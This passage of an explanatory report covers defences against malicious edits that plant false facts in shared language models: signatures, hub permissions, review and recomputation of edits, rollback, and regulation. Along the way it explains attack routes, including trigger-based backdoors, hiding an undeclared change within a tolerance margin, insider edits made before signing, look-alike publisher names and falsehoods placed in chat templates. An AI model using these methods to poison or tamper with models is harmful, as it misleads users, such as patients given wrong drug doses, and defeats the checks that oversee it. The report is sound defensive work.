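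Detection also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no practical test can find by querying it. Even a tester who can also query a clean version cannot find an input on which the two differ, because that would amount to forging a digital signature. For certain simple kinds of network, a tester with full access to the weights still cannot detect the backdoor.

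These proofs concern secret triggers. A false fact meant for all users has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, so anyone who asks the right question can see it. But an attacker could also make the model state the falsehood only when a trigger is present.

A trusted earlier copy helps even here, because the checker can compare weights as well as answers. One of Tanveer's backdoored models differed from the original in only about 0.0002% of its weights, and its top predictions matched the original's on all eight test prompts. Comparing the two models' weights revealed a large outlier. Without the original, a check of the matrices' singular values flagged only one of the two changed matrices. A comparison may not reveal what a change does, but the host can reject any change that the contributor can't explain.

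After an ordinary training run, which changes almost every weight, the host can instead ask the model's old and new versions a fixed list of important questions and have an expert check the answers that differ. If 200 of 10,000 answers have changed, a pharmacist needs to check only those 200. Unlike a search for edits, this check can establish whether the new answers are false, but only for questions on the list.

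## Controlling who may change a model: signing, permissions and review

Detection methods look for false facts already in a model. Operators and hubs can also limit who may change a model, and check each change before others receive it. Software developers have long protected code this way, and hubs have begun to use some of the same tools for models.

### What a signature proves

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The publisher's computer calculates a hash for every file in the model, such as the weights and the configuration, then signs the list of hashes with a private key, which the publisher keeps secret. The signature goes into a separate file, so signing does not alter the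 model.

Anyone who downloads the model can check the signature with the matching public key. Their computer then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the signed list. If someone has changed even one weight since the publisher signed, a hash won't match. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry alliance, recommends one signature for the whole list. With a separate signature for each file, somebody could combine the weights of one version with the settings of another, and every signature would still be valid.

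A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key signed exactly these files, not that the model's answers are true. Huynh and Hardouin could have signed PoisonGPT under the misspelled name EleuterAI, and the check would have failed only if the user had told the program to expect EleutherAI. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models have users enter the signing account's email address, but someone who copied that address from a fake page would be no safer.

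The timing of the signature also matters. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, so it recommends signing as early as possible. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. If an employee planted a false fact before then, the edited model would still get a valid signature.

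Signing is more useful against someone who breaks into the hub. Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders’ hands* (2026) reports that the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave OpenAI's models access to internal datasets and service credentials. If an intruder replaced a signed model under its genuine name, everyone who checked the signature would notice. Signing protects only the users who check, although the Coalition for Secure AI considers the risk from a malicious hub "completely eliminated".

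Few publishers sign their models yet. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, while IBM calls its signatures experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, automatically signed each model during upload. Each signature named the uploader's account and was recorded in a public log. Publishers don't have to do anything, but an intruder who controlled the hub could probably sign an altered model in any user's name. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* also describes a flaw in Sigstore, the signing system used on Kaggle, that let an attacker turn a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

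Hugging Face, the largest hub, leaves model signing to its users. Its *Hub documentation* lists access tokens, roles, signed changes and malware scanning as security features, but not model signing. Experience with program code suggests that many publishers won't sign unless they have to. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 changes on GitHub and found valid signatures on only a third of them. Fewer than a fifth of the contributors had signed anything. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, want hubs to make signing compulsory.

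### Permissions on Hugging Face

An organisation with many members has to decide who can publish in its name. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* describes four roles. Members with the read role can only view the organisation's models. Contributors can also create models and change the ones they created. Members with the write role can change, rename or delete any of the organisation's models, and administrators can also manage other members. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* explains that organisations on paid plans can divide their models into groups with separate permissions, so that, for example, someone who works on a cancer model cannot change the one for children's medicine.

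Outsiders can only open a pull request, as SFconvertbot did, and someone with write access has to accept it. Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* does not mention a way to require a second person's approval, and members with the write role can change files without a pull request. One careless or dishonest member may therefore be able to alter a model that thousands of people download.

Git, the software that tracks a model's files, checks who uploads a change but not who wrote it. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* points out that anybody can therefore record a change under the name Elon Musk. Authors can choose to sign their changes with a personal key, and Hugging Face then marks those changes as verified. This would help an owner recognise a change that someone else had submitted in a colleague's name, but not a false fact in a change that the colleague really made.

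### What Wikipedia does with edits from strangers

Wikipedia lets almost anyone change almost any article, but the English edition limits some pages to more experienced editors. Only accounts that are at least four days old and have made ten edits can change a semi-protected page, and only administrators can change a fully protected one. On pages with a setting called pending changes, most readers don't see a newcomer's edit until an experienced editor has accepted it. Volunteers also patrol new edits, a program called ClueBot NG undoes obvious vandalism, and every page keeps its full history, so restoring an earlier version takes a few clicks.

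Obvious damage to Wikipedia disappears quickly. Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave (2004), in *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations*, found that half of the mass deletions they studied, in which someone wipes most of a page, lasted less than three minutes. The figure is old, and Wikipedia was much smaller then.

False statements last longer. The philosopher P. D. Magnus planted some in Wikipedia articles about philosophers and reported in *Early Response to False Claims in Wikipedia* (2008) that editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. People also find plausible falsehoods hard to recognise. In *Disinformation on the Web* (2016), Kumar, West and Leskovec reported that people shown a genuine article and a hoax identified the hoax only 66% of the time, when guessing would have achieved 50%. Wikipedia's pending changes system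 would not necessarily stop such an edit either, because reviewers are only supposed to look for obvious problems and do not vouch for the facts.

Even with readable text and thousands of volunteers, a believable false fact on Wikipedia often survives its first two days. Weight updates are harder to check, because a patroller can compare an old sentence with the new one and look up the source, but can't do that with a block of numbers. Readers are also less likely to catch a false fact in a model, since it appears only to those who ask about it, while everyone who opens an article on aspirin can see a false sentence in it, even if they came for something else. Restoring a Wikipedia page corrects it for every later visitor, but a downloaded model keeps the false fact until its owner replaces the file.

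A shared model could have some of Wikipedia's advantages if contributors submitted readable edit requests and only the server could turn them into weight updates.

### One edit from request to release

Suppose a regulator lowers the maximum daily dose of a drug from 40 mg to 20 mg, and a hospital pharmacist wants a shared medical model to give the new figure. The table sets out a full review of this edit. No one appears to have published a test of the whole procedure, but some of the steps are routine elsewhere.

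| Step | Main cost | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the contributor | Excludes people who cannot prove who they are | Routine for software |
| Require a readable request with a source | Contributors give up confidentiality | OneEdit tested readable requests, but without sources |
| Have someone else check the fact | Expert time for every request | Common in publishing, untested for model edits |
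| Recompute the weight update | Minutes of computing | Only proposed |
| Test related and unrelated questions | Blocks honest edits that have side effects | Routine in editing research |
| Release to a few users first | Delays urgent corrections | Routine for software, weak against rare facts |
| Log the update | Storage and record-keeping | OneEdit tested removal, but not of malicious edits |

The hospital has vouched for the pharmacist's account, which can propose edits but not approve them. A hub could apply the same idea to uploads by letting only verified members publish. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* notes that this would make it harder for independent researchers and amateurs to take part. Irene Solaiman, who heads public policy at Hugging Face, fears that repeated attacks will force open platforms to restrict access. The company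 has so far chosen to monitor its systems more closely and renew its administrators' access tokens more often. Identity checks would not stop a thief who had taken over the pharmacist's account, but they would let the hospital see whose account to investigate.

A request to change a drug's dose names the drug, the old dose and the new one, and links to the regulator's notice. A reviewer at another institution finds the notice on the regulator's own site and confirms the figure. Only this check can establish that the edit is true. Zheng and colleagues merged 5,000 edits in one experiment. If each check takes five minutes, one person would need 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks, to review that many requests. An operator could save time by checking every dose but only a sample of less dangerous facts. Contributors should not be able to find out in advance which requests will be sampled.

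### Recomputing the update

After the reviewer approves the request, the server calculates the weight update from it. If the hospital has also sent its own update, the server can compare the two. In the toy ROME edit at the start, the correct update for the subject with the key (1,0) was the first of these matrices. Suppose the hospital sends the second.

$$\text{correct: } \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{sent: } \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

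The extra 0.3 does not affect the requested subject, so testing the new dose would not reveal it. But it changes the output for the key (0,1), which belongs to a different subject, and the hospital did not declare that change.

With a real model, the two updates would rarely match exactly. The editing program searches for the target value step by step, and small differences in software or hardware can slightly change the result. The server therefore has to tolerate some deviation, and a saboteur could try to hide a second edit within that margin. In the example, the undeclared part is about 21% as large as the correct update and would be easy to notice, but a smaller one might pass. It is safer for the server to discard the hospital's numbers and apply its own.

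This moves the risk to whoever runs the server. As with Grok's prompt, the software should refuse any update that a second person has not approved.

### Testing and releasing it

Before release, the operator asks the edited model related questions, such as ones that use the drug's brand name or ask whether 30 mg a day is safe. The operator also asks unrelated questions, which should include some about other drugs of the same class, where the edit is most likely to change answers by mistake. Many edits made in good faith would fail such a test, because ROME often changes answers about neighbouring subjects, so a correct new dose could come with wrong doses for similar drugs. The operator would be right to hold back such an edit and try another editing method, even though the pharmacist had done nothing wrong.

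A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first. This is a good way to find broad damage, such as a model that writes gibberish, but a poor way to find a false fact that users rarely ask about. Suppose the service answers a million questions a day and one in 100,000 concerns this drug. If 1% of users have the new version, they will ask about the drug once every ten days on average. They would also have to recognise a wrong answer and report it. Users can also like a faulty model, as the people who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o before its release did.

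The log should contain the request, the source, the names of the contributor and the reviewer, and the update itself. ROME edits take little storage because the server only has to keep two vectors, whose product is the update. In GPT-J, these vectors contain 20,480 numbers in total. Verma and Patel recommend that hubs keep tamper-proof logs of uploads, changes and deletions. Otherwise, an insider who planted a fact could also delete the record of it.

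### Rolling back an edit that others have built on

If an update that plants a false fact gets through anyway, the server can subtract the logged copy from the model's weights. If no other change has followed, this restores the earlier weights, apart from tiny rounding errors. Later edits complicate the removal because the server computed them for a model that already contained the false update.

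The toy example shows how this goes wrong. The original matrix returned every vector unchanged. The false edit made (1,0) map to (0,1), and as a side effect the output for a neighbouring subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) became (0, 1.4). Suppose another hospital notices that the model now gives a wrong answer about the neighbour and repairs it with a second ROME edit. To return the output to (0.6, 0.8), this edit has to add

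$$(0.6,\ 0.8) - (0,\ 1.4) = (0.6,\ -0.6)$$

The server then discovers the false edit and subtracts it. This removes the damage to the neighbour, but the repair is still in the matrix, so the neighbour's output becomes

$$(0.6,\ 0.8) + (0.6,\ -0.6) = (1.2,\ 0.2)$$

The answer about the neighbour was right before the rollback and may now be wrong. The output for the subject of the false edit is also still off, at (1.36, −0.36) instead of the original (1, 0), because the subject's key overlaps with the neighbour's.

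The server can avoid this by restoring the last version before the false edit and recomputing every later edit from its request. In the example, the repair then has nothing to correct, and the matrix returns to its original state. At MEMIT's speed of ten facts in under three minutes, replaying 1,000 later edits would take less than five hours. If ordinary training followed the false edit, the operator would have to repeat that training, which can take far more computation.

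Replaying only works if the server has kept the requests, and CollabEdit's server never receives them. Replaying also has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded, on other models trained on the false answers, or on a prescription that a doctor wrote while the model was giving the wrong dose. The operator can at least use the log to work out how long the model gave that dose and warn the institutions that used it.

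### Verified updates, locked models and declaration badges

As one of three proposals for protecting models shared on hubs, Youssef and colleagues want hubs to verify that a published model resulted from the training its publisher describes. Publishers rarely describe that training in a form anyone could check. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that publishers declared the training datasets for only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, and named the base model for 29.6%.

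Even with a full description, checking it would usually mean repeating the training, which Huynh and Hardouin pointed out is expensive and produces random differences. Targeted edits are much more realistic to verify because a server can recompute them in minutes.

An easier check can establish which model a copy came from. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a free program that compares the structure and weights of two models to tell whether they share an origin. It could expose a publisher who presents somebody else's model as new. But it relies on features of the weights that survive further training, so it would probably identify an edited copy of Qwen as Qwen without detecting the edit.

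Publishers could also sign a statement about how they made a model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends this, and OpenSSF plans to add such details to its signing format. A publisher could still sign a false statement, but users could stop trusting that publisher if they discovered the lie.

The second proposal is for models that only the holder of a private key can edit without damaging their general abilities. Any other edit would do enough damage for users to notice. ROME sometimes causes such collapses by accident, and this defence would cause them deliberately. Youssef and colleagues admit that it may be hard to build, and there appears to be no working example as of December 2026.

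Locking a model is difficult partly because people have good reasons to change downloaded weights. Shrinking a model to run on a laptop, for example, slightly alters nearly all of its weights. A locked model would have to keep working after these changes but break after a ROME edit, which alters only one matrix. Anyone who wanted to adapt the model for medicine or law would need the key, and a dishonest key holder could still plant false facts. An attacker without the key could put the false statement in the chat template instead of changing the weights.

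Declaration badges would be the easiest of the three to introduce. Publishers who disclosed their editing methods and the facts they had changed would get a badge and a prominent place in the hub's collections. Youssef and colleagues present this voluntary scheme as a way to encourage openness where compulsory checks are impractical. Few publishers declare their training data, so many would probably ignore the scheme, although some might take part in the hope of more downloads.

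A saboteur could declare nine honest edits, leave out a tenth that plants a false fact, and still earn the badge. Users who took the badge as a sign of safety would then be more likely to believe the false fact. A hub could reduce this risk by checking the declaration before awarding the badge. If a copy differs from a known original only by edits, KSTER can estimate how many subjects were changed, and the hub could compare that number with the declaration. If the copy was also trained further, the hub would mostly have to rely on what the publisher declared.

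### The EU AI Act and security guidance

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to prevent malicious edits. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures against data poisoning, which manipulates the training data, and model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components. A hospital with the right to submit edits, or an employee with access to the weights, may not count as an unauthorised third party. The part about poisoning is not limited to unauthorised third parties, so it may cover them.

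The duty does not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Editing one fact would probably not count as a significant design change.

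Article 15 also applies to finished systems for high-risk uses, so it does not oblige a hub to check the models it hosts. Under separate duties in force since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as a systemic risk, they must also ensure adequate cybersecurity. None of these duties specifically requires a developer to sign a model or list the facts it has edited.

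The best-known security guidance, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. It distinguishes attackers who poison the training data from those who change the model directly, for example by sending malicious updates in joint training. Its suggested defences include cleaning the training data, inspecting models and combining participants' updates in ways that limit the influence of outliers. NIST warns that existing defences have limitations.

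OWASP, a software security non-profit, covers the problem in two entries of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025), one on supply chains and one on data and model poisoning. It advises users to take models only from verifiable sources, check signatures and hashes, and record where training data came from. It cites PoisonGPT as an example of tampering.
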